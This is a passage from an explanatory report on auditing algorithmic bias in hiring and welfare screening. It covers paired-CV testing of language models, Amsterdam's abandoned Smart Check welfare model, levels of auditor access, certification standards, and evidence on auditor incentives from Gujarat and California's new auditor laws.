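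Even a precise test would not settle whether a tool breaks the law. In a student thesis, *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, Deman (2026) argues that the AI Act treats bias as a technical problem of product safety and leaves the legal judgement on discrimination to existing equality law.

### Testing with invented applicants

A tester who invents the applicants knows exactly which group each one belongs to. The usual method is to write one CV, copy it with a name that suggests another group, and compare the tool's decisions. Because the two versions are otherwise identical, this method needs fewer cases than a comparison of real applicants.

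Suppose a tester submits 200 such pairs and the tool selects 60 men and 50 women. If these were 400 unrelated applicants, the difference in selection rates would have a p-value of 0.26. But the tool treated both versions alike in 180 pairs, so only 20 pairs show a difference, 15 in favour of the man and 5 in favour of the woman. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. The difference is therefore statistically significant at the 5% level, although the impact ratio of 0.83 passes the four-fifths rule.

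The method can still miss most of a tool's bias. If the call-centre tool doesn't receive applicants' names, it would give both copies the same score and pass the test. Its unequal treatment of suitable women would then have to come from other details in their applications, which the tester left unchanged.

Invented CVs work well for testing language models, which can read a CV as a person would and whose responses vary with the name on it. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) reviews such studies and reports mixed results. Wilson and Caliskan found that models favoured CVs with white-associated names over those with Black-associated names in 85% of tests. An and colleagues found that several leading models scored women higher than men but marked Black men down. Gaebler and colleagues found moderate bias when models assessed applications for teaching jobs. Because these studies used different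 models and tasks, it is hard to tell whether their results differ because of the models or the tests.

### Ten tests on the same ten models

In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) gave the same ten models ten tests of gender bias. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large, and newer versions have since replaced some of them. The tests had 268 questions in total, 12 to 40 per test, and covered 40 occupations. The researchers asked each model every question three times. They then converted the answers to a common scale, on which a positive score means an answer favoured men or fitted the stereotype of the job, and a negative score means it favoured women.

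| Test | What the model has to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describe an invented person | +0.57 |
| WinoBias | Work out whom a pronoun refers to | +0.27 |
| OpinionQA | Answer a survey about work | +0.19 |
| Discrim-Eval | Make a yes-or-no decision about a named person | 0.00 |
| BOLD | Write freely, with software rating the tone | −0.04 |
| Reference Letters | Write a reference | −0.04 |
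| Hiring | Choose between two equal candidates | −0.37 |
| BiasLab | Agree or disagree with mirrored statements | −0.38 |
| BBQ and BiasAsker | Answer direct questions about stereotypes | Nearly always neutral |

Eight of the ten tests detected bias. The models answered "unknown" or "equal" to nearly every question in BBQ and BiasAsker, two widely cited tests, probably because they had been trained to handle such direct questions. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception on BiasAsker, where it answered "equal" in only 45% of the comparisons.

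The figure of eight is somewhat high. The researchers measured detection by averaging the absolute values of the models' scores, which gives a result above zero even if the scores are pure noise. The evidence is firmer for the five tests with the largest average scores, because the sign of the scores stayed the same in at least 95% of repeated samples of the questions. For Discrim-Eval and Reference Letters, the sign changed in about half of the samples.

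The tests disagreed completely about which models were most biased. On WinoBias, Mistral Large had the strongest bias of all ten models, at 0.83, but on the hiring test it scored exactly 0. Qwen3-235B had the strongest bias on the hiring test, at −0.83, but only 0.18 on WinoBias. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. In its basic form, without a correction for ties, the formula is:

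W = 12S / [m² × (n³ − n)]

Each test ranks the models, and the ranks that each model receives are added up. Kendall's W is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average, divided by the largest value that sum could take. If eight tests all ranked nine models in the same order, the totals would run from 8 to 72, and W would be 1. The actual result was 0.07, below the average of 0.12 for random rankings (p = 0.83). The calculation left out the two neutral tests and Claude Sonnet 4, which refused to choose between candidates on the basis of names.

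One plausible explanation was that the models were too similar to rank, and another was that the tests measured different things. To find out, the researchers added six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, that differed more from the others. They checked how well a ranking from half of a test's questions matched one from the other half. This reliability score rose from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, and it also rose for BiasLab and OpinionQA. The similarity of the original models had therefore been part of the problem.

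But the tests still disagreed. W was 0.13 for all 16 models and 0.11 for the six weaker ones alone, neither distinguishable from chance. The weaker group scored as more biased than the stronger one on only two of six tests. Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different things, but they don't claim to have proved it. This part of the study did not include their two most reliable tests, Hiring and WinoBias.

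Models tended to follow stereotypes when they wrote freely or resolved a pronoun, but they tended to favour women when they had to pick a candidate or take a position. Training may have corrected visible decisions more than the associations behind ordinary text. An employer that uses one model to write job advertisements and to choose candidates could therefore face opposite biases in the two tasks.

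Tests of social class gave similar results. Models chose the working-class candidate over the one from an elite background in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, and the tests again disagreed on the ranking (W = 0.10, p = 0.82). The age tests showed some agreement (W = 0.32, p = 0.012), but this result was based on seven models and was no longer significant when the researchers left out tests on which models gave nearly uniform answers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose by age but would choose by class. Guey and colleagues suggest reporting refusals separately, since counting them as fair would reward a model for not answering.

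The study has several limits. The researchers rebuilt all ten tests instead of running the original software. Two of the tests were their own, although leaving out BiasLab barely changed the ranking result. They used only English and did not test race or combined groups. With nine models and eight tests, they could rule out strong agreement between tests but not weak agreement. They estimate that the hiring test would need about 38 questions instead of 12 to rank such similar models reliably, and BiasLab about 1,000 instead of 32. Longer tests would make each ranking more stable but would not make different tests agree.

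This evidence is a strong reason not to choose a supplier by its score on a single bias test. It also shows a weakness in any standard that lets providers choose their own test, since a provider could pick the format in which its model scores best. A standard could instead require the format closest to actual use. For example, a tool that scores one CV at a time should be tested on that task, with the same instructions and cut-off that the employer will use.

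### Neutral results from tools that don't work

A tool can also pass a bias test because it is inaccurate. Suppose the call-centre company replaced its tool with a lottery that invited 35% of applicants. Since 40% of the men and 40% of the women are suitable, the lottery would on average satisfy all four common fairness measures. But only 40% of the people it invited would be suitable, compared with 80% for the original tool.

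Webster ran two experiments on eight widely used AI platforms. The first compared their scores for invented CVs that were matched except for signals of race and gender. The scores showed bias, but it varied with the job and the combination of characteristics, and some models marked candidates down for any demographic signal. The second gave the platforms CVs that didn't fit the job and CVs with manipulated keywords. Several models that had seemed relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant. Webster calls this an "illusion of neutrality" and wants audits to test competence as well as bias.

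The result of a bias test can also be trusted only if the tool being tested gives stable output. Webster describes an audit by Rhea and colleagues of two commercial tools that predict personality, in which the output changed with irrelevant details such as the file format of a CV. If men and women tend to submit different formats, such a tool could show a gender gap unrelated to the CVs' content.

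Results from tools in use can look better. Kassir and colleagues studied 60 models that a commercial platform built for 26 employers. The models assessed about 400,000 candidates, and the average impact ratios were 0.93 for Black compared with white candidates and 0.98 for women compared with men. The researchers work with the platform, so Webster advises caution. The ratio of 0.93 is well above four-fifths, but with so many candidates it probably reflects a real difference.

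Checking the tool's competence would add little to the cost of a bias test. The tester could include CVs from clearly unsuitable applicants among the invented ones and submit some CVs twice in different formats. A tool would fail if it scored the unsuitable applicants as highly as the others or gave the same CV two different scores.

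## A complete trial of the procedure: Amsterdam's welfare screening model

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city chose a fairness measure, tested the model, corrected it and tested it again in live use. It gave the model and its documentation to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Such openness is unusual, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is still little evidence on how public-sector AI systems behave in the organisations that use them.

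Amsterdam had reason to be careful because an algorithm had helped the national government wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The scandal brought down the government in 2021.

### How Smart Check worked

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted the Smart Check model to take over the caseworker's first screening, refer fewer people to investigators and make a larger share of those referrals correct. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

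Smart Check was an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from its variables, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 variables, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

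Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigations department. An employee there first checked whether the case merited investigation, and someone else made the final decision on the benefit, according to the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*.

### One model, four measures

In May 2022 the city ran the first version on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, gives these figures for the first model:

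| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Group worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: share of all applicants flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate: share of flagged applicants wrongly flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| False positive share: share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate: share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

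By the false discovery rate, the model treated Dutch applicants worse, because a flag on a Dutch person was more often a mistake. The other three measures point the other way. Two equations connect them:

false positive share = selection rate × false discovery rate

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The second equation implies base rates of about 60% for non-Dutch and 47% for Dutch applicants. Caseworkers flagged only around 7% of the beneficiary population, so these figures must come from a sample with an unusually high share of problem cases.

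The city chose to equalise the false positive share because an unjustified investigation can do real harm, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate because it requires the true outcome only for flagged applicants. For the false positive rate, the city would also need to know how many of the people it never investigated had done nothing wrong.

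The drawback of this choice is that equal false positive shares give unequal false positive rates when base rates differ. If the false positive share were 15% in both groups, the base rates above would give false positive rates of 37% for non-Dutch and 28% for Dutch applicants. Among people with nothing wrong in their applications, non-Dutch applicants would still be more likely to be flagged.

By the city's measure, the first model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city then applied the same test to its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

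### Reweighting the training data

To correct the bias by nationality, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Kamiran and Calders, in *Data preprocessing techniques*, describe a standard way to do this. Each record gets a weight that depends on the person's group and outcome:

weight = (share of records in the group × share with the outcome) / share with both

The numerator is the share of records that would have both if group and outcome were unrelated. Kamiran and Calders illustrate the method with ten job applicants, five women and five men:

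| Applicants | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful women | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Unsuccessful women | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Successful men | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Unsuccessful men | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Before weighting, 40% of the women and 80% of the men succeed. After weighting, 60% of each group succeed. The model requires data on each person's sex only during training, not when it assesses new applicants.

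Following this pattern, Amsterdam gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one among past cases that had merited investigation. It did the reverse among the other cases. In testing, the gap in the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation.

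The correction substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, as often happens when base rates differ. It also widened the gap in the false positive rate between full-time parents, whose rate was already higher, and other applicants. The city missed this because its bias analysis didn't look at whether applicants had children. It also did not try to correct the bias against men.

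Later simulations help explain such effects. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without reweighting on 3,000 accurately labelled artificial datasets. They found that reweighting pulls each group's predicted risk towards the overall average, and that small groups usually move furthest because the larger group dominates the average. When a minority had the higher base rate, reweighting raised the share of its true cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the increase.

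A missed case in medicine leaves a sick person without care, but a lower score in welfare screening spares the applicant an investigation, so the burden of reweighting falls on the group whose scores rise. Whether this shift is fair depends on the accuracy of the labels, which come from past investigators' judgements. If investigators judged non-Western applicants too harshly, reweighting may correct some of that bias. If their judgements were accurate, reweighting makes the model underestimate one group's risk and overestimate the other's.

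Ionescu and colleagues gave their models each person's group as an input, whereas Smart Check had no data on nationality. The weights could therefore work only through features correlated with nationality, which makes the weights' effects harder to predict. This may be how a correction for nationality affected parents.

### The live pilot

Smart Check began screening real applicants in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's register entry gives April to July. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

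The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Smart Check wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants. It also failed at its main task, because it sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had and its flags were hardly more likely to be correct. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

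The register entry lists Smart Check as out of use, but it still describes the model as better than staff at assessing applications and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after it stopped the pilot. The entry includes the results of the early tests but not those of the pilot.

### Why the live results differed

The people in the training data differed greatly from the applicants Smart Check screened in practice. More than half of the past cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of the beneficiary population. The data also covered only people the city had already investigated, so the model learned little about ordinary applicants.

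This probably explains much of the increase in investigations. Suppose half of the training cases merited investigation but only 7% of live applications did, and the two sets were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. Adjusting for the lower base rate gives 1.27 × 0.07 / 0.93, or about 0.10, which is a probability of 9%. On these assumptions, the city was investigating people even when there was a nine-in-ten chance that their applications did not merit investigation. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the cut-off was too low, and notes that the city could easily have raised it.

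The cut-off explains less readily why the bias changed direction. The correction may have been too strong for the new applicants. If nationality and problem applications were less closely linked among them than in the training data, the same weights would overcorrect. Ionescu and colleagues saw something similar with one type of model, a decision tree. Before reweighting, the tree missed almost equal shares of true cases in two groups, but reweighting created a gap of 4.3 percentage points.

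The labels are another possible cause. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation, and investigators used the same kind of judgement to decide which flags were wrong during the pilot. If they found fault more readily with non-Dutch applicants, they would have confirmed more of the flags on those applicants. The model would then have appeared biased against Dutch nationals even if it had treated both groups alike.

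Chance may also have affected the pilot's result. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's would be about 1.22, as in the pilot, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.93 to 1.62, which includes 1, meaning equal rates. If the model wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women instead, the ratio would be about the same, but the interval would run from 1.01 to 1.47 and just exclude 1. A pilot of this size could reveal a large bias but could not reliably measure a moderate one.

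The city also could not tell whether the model was fairer than its caseworkers would have been with the same applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, Smart Check had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center, however, describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model.

### What the journalists could check

Data protection law barred the city from giving the journalists individual applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests that city staff ran on the real data, and the staff sent back the totals. The tests covered eight demographic characteristics, three datasets, and the model before and after reweighting. Lighthouse Reports suggests using the same arrangement to examine other public systems.

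The journalists had to trust the city to run the tests honestly. They saw no sign of manipulation, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports, some of which were unflattering. But the city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same. The small differences between groups are therefore less certain than two decimal places suggest.

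The totals also covered only one characteristic at a time. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that a model corrected for nationality could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Separate totals for women and for non-Dutch applicants can't show whether this happened.

### The welfare recipients' objection

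The city consulted widely, and Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, withheld its approval.

City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. After the council criticized it, they reduced the number of variables and dropped age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, because it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council then stopped taking part, and the city carried on. *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), a notice about the project, credits the council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm. The council did influence the choice of variables, but the notice omits its main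 conclusion, that the experiment should end.

The city abolished the council in January 2024. In the official notice, it explained that an evaluation had found the participation system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The notice did not mention Smart Check.

A bias test could not have resolved the council's objection, because even a model with identical error rates for every group would have profiled all applicants to find a small number of offenders. Amnesty International (2026), in *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders*, goes further and wants governments to outlaw such profiling in social security.

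### Failure or success?

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* presents the case as a failure of the recommended method, because Amsterdam followed all the advice and still got a biased model that worked no better than its staff. De Zwart thinks the city used every available tool on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, worried that the protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified.

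The case can also be read as a success, because the city looked for bias, found it and stopped. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. In Amsterdam, live testing and an official willing to act on the results limited the damage to one pilot.

This is a good argument for testing systems in use, but it also shows a weakness in checks before launch, because the reweighted model had passed the city's chosen test. The draft European bias standard recommends testing real-world outcomes but does not require it, so a provider that followed the standard might have stopped after that first test and put the model into service.

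Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, likewise argues that a solution will take trial and error, and that someone has to bear the consequences of the mistakes. The city could have spared welfare applicants those consequences by continuing to run the model without acting on its scores, as it had in 2022. Experts could then have checked a random sample of both flagged and unflagged applications. This would have produced better evidence about the model's errors, though it would not have satisfied people who opposed profiling itself.

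Stopping the pilot did not make the welfare system fair, because the city went back to caseworkers, who by its own analysis wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". In a 2024 draft letter to the city council, the city listed its safeguards against bias in handling applications. A second person checks every decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the city doesn't ask applicants about their religion or origin. None of these would show whether caseworkers still wrongly flag more women than men. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

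## How an independent audit works and who pays the auditor

The journalists who examined Smart Check had to trust the city to run their tests honestly, and many outside examiners of AI systems are in a similar position. An audit's findings depend on its criteria, how much the company lets the auditor see, and whether the auditor stands to lose by reporting problems.

### From scope to follow-up

Suppose the call-centre company wants an audit of its screening tool. The table lists the audit's steps in order, with one way each could go wrong.

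| Step | What a careful auditor does | What a careless auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Examines the scores and the invitations that recruiters send after seeing them | Examines only the scores |
| Criteria | Decides before testing that the tool may invite suitable men and suitable women at rates no more than five percentage points apart | Promises to "consider" differences between groups |
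| Access | Obtains application records and a working copy of the tool | Accepts a summary from the provider |
| Testing | Has experts judge a random sample of applications, including rejected ones, without seeing the scores | Tests only on people the company hired |
| Findings | Concludes that the tool fails, because the rates are 80% and 55% | Describes the gap without judging it |
| Report | Gives the method, the counts and anything left unchecked | Writes that the tool passed |
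| Follow-up | Tests the corrected tool again | Stops after the report |

The experts' judgements are the expensive part, but without them the auditor would know little about the rejected applicants.

An audit's scope often shrinks for practical reasons. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reports that an audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics covered a single product because the auditors lacked access to others. The paper also found that many audits measure a model's accuracy and present the result as the performance of the whole system. An audit of the call-centre tool that did this would leave out the recruiters' decisions.

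### Four kinds of examiner

| Examiner | Who chooses the examiner | Usual access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reviewer | The company | Data, documents and the model | Answers to the company's managers |
| Hired outside auditor | Usually the company | Whatever the contract allows | Wants to keep the client |
| Government inspector | The regulator | Whatever the law lets the regulator demand | Has limited time and may lack expertise |
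| Outsider without the company's help | Nobody | What any user can see | Can seldom find the cause of a problem |

An internal reviewer can test every version of a tool before release, which an outsider is unlikely to do. But the managers who want to launch the tool may also decide what happens to the reviewer's findings. Self-assessment under the EU AI Act has the same weakness.

Outsiders who work without the company's help are the most independent, and Global Witness's investigation of Facebook job advertisements shows that they can uncover serious disparities. But they may take a legal risk, because many websites' terms of service forbid automated data collection. Auditors in the United States have feared prosecution under a computer crime law for breaching such terms (Farley and Lansang, 2025, *AI Auditing*). In 2020 a federal court declined to treat researchers' breaches as crimes,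 but the fear persisted.

Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents from the research literature and kept 58 about audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. Most of these audits had no external, independent auditor, and nearly 75% took an internal approach. Over half of the documents didn't specify an auditor's role, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. In aviation, by contrast, outside auditors complete set training and work to a common standard.

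These figures don't measure how many AI products on the market have had an independent audit. About two-thirds of the documents propose a method instead of applying an existing one. The search, which ended in November 2024, covered mainly academic databases, where commercial audits that clients keep private would not appear. The review suggests that insiders do so much of the work because they already have the data and the model.

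### What each level of access reveals

Farley and Lansang give an invented example of an insurer that uses AI to set premiums. An auditor submits test applications and finds that people in certain parts of town consistently get higher quotes, but the tests don't explain why. With access to the insurer's systems, the auditor discovers that the model relies on old data from when those areas had many young drivers and therefore more accidents, which the insurer can now fix.

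| Access | What the auditor of a hiring tool can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Submit matched applications and compare the scores | How the tool treats the company's real applicants, and why |
| Data and documents | Calculate error rates for real applicants and check where the labels came from | Whether the records are complete and match the tool in use |
| The model itself | Run thousands of variations, see which variables matter and retrain the tool without one of them | How recruiters use the scores |

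Each level of access adds information, so an auditor with the model but no applicant records would also miss a great deal. Queries are still useful when the auditor has everything else, because the auditor can send the same applications to the live tool and to the copy the provider supplied, and check that the scores match.

The quality of the data matters as much as the level of access. In *Access Denied* (2025), Zaccour, Binns and Rocher simulated audits of two systems, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. They compared three kinds of access: aggregate statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, and individual records without them. Removing or blurring details in individual records to protect privacy could greatly increase errors in estimating whether groups receive equal results, even though this is among the simplest tasks in auditing.

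Among all 1,000 call-centre applicants, the impact ratio for women is 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.77. Suppose the company protects its applicants' privacy by giving the auditor only a random tenth of the records, in which the tool invited 25 of 60 men and 10 of 40 women. The ratio in this sample is 0.60, but the interval runs from 0.32 to 1.11, so the auditor could no longer rule out that the tool invites men and women at equal rates.

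Privacy is a good reason for caution about giving outside auditors data, and the AI Act restricts the sharing of sensitive data. Auditors could instead work on the company's premises, or send it code to run, as the journalists did in Amsterdam. Trade secrets are a weaker excuse. Davis and colleagues note that auditors of medical devices and corporate IT systems routinely get full access, although those industries also have intellectual property to protect.

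### What a management certificate shows

Some audits mainly examine how an organisation manages AI, rather than the product itself. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, sets requirements for an organisation, such as assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and reviewing its own performance. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, which reads the company's procedures, interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the procedures. Certificates normally last three years, with shorter checks in between. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies, including the competence of their auditors.

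Suppose the provider of the call-centre tool has a written procedure that requires staff to test each new version for bias and a manager to review the result. The certification auditor picks three versions and finds a test report and a manager's signature for each. One report shows the tool's 25-point gap between suitable men and suitable women, which the manager accepted because the client was waiting. The provider has followed its procedure. An alert auditor might question the manager's decision, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum gap.

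A buyer therefore can't learn from the certificate how often the tool rejects suitable women, which measure of fairness the provider chose, or whether the training labels were fair. The certificate may not even cover the tool, because a company can seek certification for only part of its business. ISO/IEC 42006 is meant to ensure better certifiers, which would make certificates more reliable evidence of good management, but certification still wouldn't be a test of the product.

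Good management still matters because a product test covers one version on one set of applicants, and the next update may change the result. A provider that routinely tests its tools is more likely to notice the change. A buyer should ask for the management certificate, with its exact scope, and recent test results for the version on sale, with counts for each group.

### Audits that comply but fall short

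Testing a product does not guarantee that it works well if the criteria are vague. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines a standard for probabilistic genotyping software, which US crime laboratories use to analyse DNA. The software compares a sample from a crime scene with a suspect's DNA and calculates how strongly the evidence links them. A laboratory has to validate the software before using it in criminal cases, partly to establish which kinds of sample it handles reliably. Judges have excluded results for samples outside that range.

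The standard, ASB 018, dates from 2020. Jin and colleagues extracted its requirements and compared them with five public validation reports from four laboratories. All five reports could pass as compliant, but they fell short of the standard's aims at every stage.

- The software's result depends heavily on an analyst's estimate of how many people contributed DNA to a sample. Two reports tested the software with the true number instead. In another, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples.
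- The reports rarely defined acceptable performance in advance. They expected results to be "high" or "close", without figures.
- One laboratory tested 169 two-person mixtures and another tested 30. Neither explained why its number was sufficient.
- One report found that the software missed true contributors in up to 16% of tests and concluded that it had performed "as expected".
- None of the reports used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample, although setting such limits was a central purpose of the exercise.

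Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to the wording of the standard. Laboratories have to "address" accuracy and "consider" wrong estimates of the number of contributors, which they can do with very little testing. The standard mentions limits on use but doesn't require anyone to set them. It also doesn't specify who must do the work, and in one case the software's developer had submitted the summary and data, according to the memo at the start of the report. A court may still count compliance in favour of admitting the evidence, as one federal court did.

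The study shows what the standard allows, but it doesn't show that the standard made validations worse. The researchers deliberately used the most lenient reading of every ambiguous requirement, and an official assessor might be stricter. Three of the reports predate the standard, and only one includes a claim of compliance with it. All five concern the same program, STRmix, which 91 US laboratories use, so they may not be typical. They also aren't independent audits in the strict sense, because each laboratory was validating software it intended to use.

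The lesson for bias standards is still persuasive. Under a rule that providers must "address differences between men and women", the call-centre tool would pass if its provider wrote a single paragraph discussing them. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards state who must do what, the minimum amount of testing and the intermediate steps that lead to a decision. They also want people other than a standard's users to help write it, because users tend to ask for flexibility. The draft European standard on bias avoids one of ASB 018's mistakes by making providers set a tolerance before they test. It would repeat another if it let providers choose how many people to include in the test.

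### An experiment with auditors' incentives

Precise criteria don't help if the auditor reports false results. The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor since 1996. The auditor measures a factory's emissions three times a year and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The written rules were strict. Auditors had to recertify every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for an inaccurate report.

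The rules did not work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and some people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Taking the measurements properly would usually have cost more than the average price, so some auditors probably did not take them all.

In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have this type of audit and randomly placed about half in a reformed system for two years. The reform had four parts:

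1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's visits, without warning and usually within a few weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings.

The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants in the old system so they could compare reported with actual pollution in both groups. Under the old system, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Such false passes were 80% less likely under the reform. Some auditors worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the reform, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing dishonest auditors with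 honest ones.

Plants in the reformed group also became cleaner, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group about six months after the last audits. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread around the average.) The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

A simple comparison helps explain the auditors' behaviour. A false report pays when:

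profit from keeping the client > chance of exposure × penalty

If a client is worth €30,000 in profit and would leave after a bad report, and a false report has a 20% chance of exposure, the penalty must exceed €150,000 to make honesty the better choice. Randomly assigning auditors reduces the gain from lying, because a plant that can't choose its auditor can't take its business elsewhere. The experiment tested all four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself, but that evidence did not come from a randomized comparison.

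A second part of the project suggests that checks alone may not be enough. The regulator's retired staff inspected randomly chosen plants more often, raising the average from about two visits a year to four. According to preliminary results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the regulator cited these plants for more violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest that too many steps separated an inspection from a penalty.

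### How far Gujarat's lesson applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold in other industries or countries. But the same basic conflict of interest arises when an AI provider chooses and pays its auditor, as in New York City's market for hiring audits. An AI auditor may be able to please a client without inventing numbers, by choosing a favourable measure, dropping a small group or testing an easy set of applicants.

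The auditor's freedom to choose what to measure, and on which applicants, is also the main obstacle to copying the Gujarat reform. Engineers there could measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, but two honest auditors of a hiring tool may disagree because they made different choices. Re-checks would work only if a standard fixed these choices and the provider kept an exact copy of the tool and data the first auditor saw. A second auditor could then repeat the calculation. In this respect, software is easier to check than a chimney, whose emissions change from day to day.

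Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. An expert in credit models may not know how to test a language model that screens CVs, so a regulator would probably have to draw auditors from separate lists for different kinds of system. A levy on providers could pay for the audits, which would cost more than they do now if current prices are too low for proper work, as they were in Gujarat. The Gujarat regulator could also fine plants or shut them down. Honest reports about AI may change little unless an authority has similar powers and uses them.

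### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Both laws cover AI in general, not bias specifically.

The first law (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) creates a status, *independent verification organisation*, for auditors with proven expertise. By January 2028 a state agency must publish the criteria for this status and procedures for withdrawing it. The audited company may pay such an organisation at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. No company has to hire one. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the agency's standards is relevant but doesn't settle the case. An earlier draft would have created a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable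 care.

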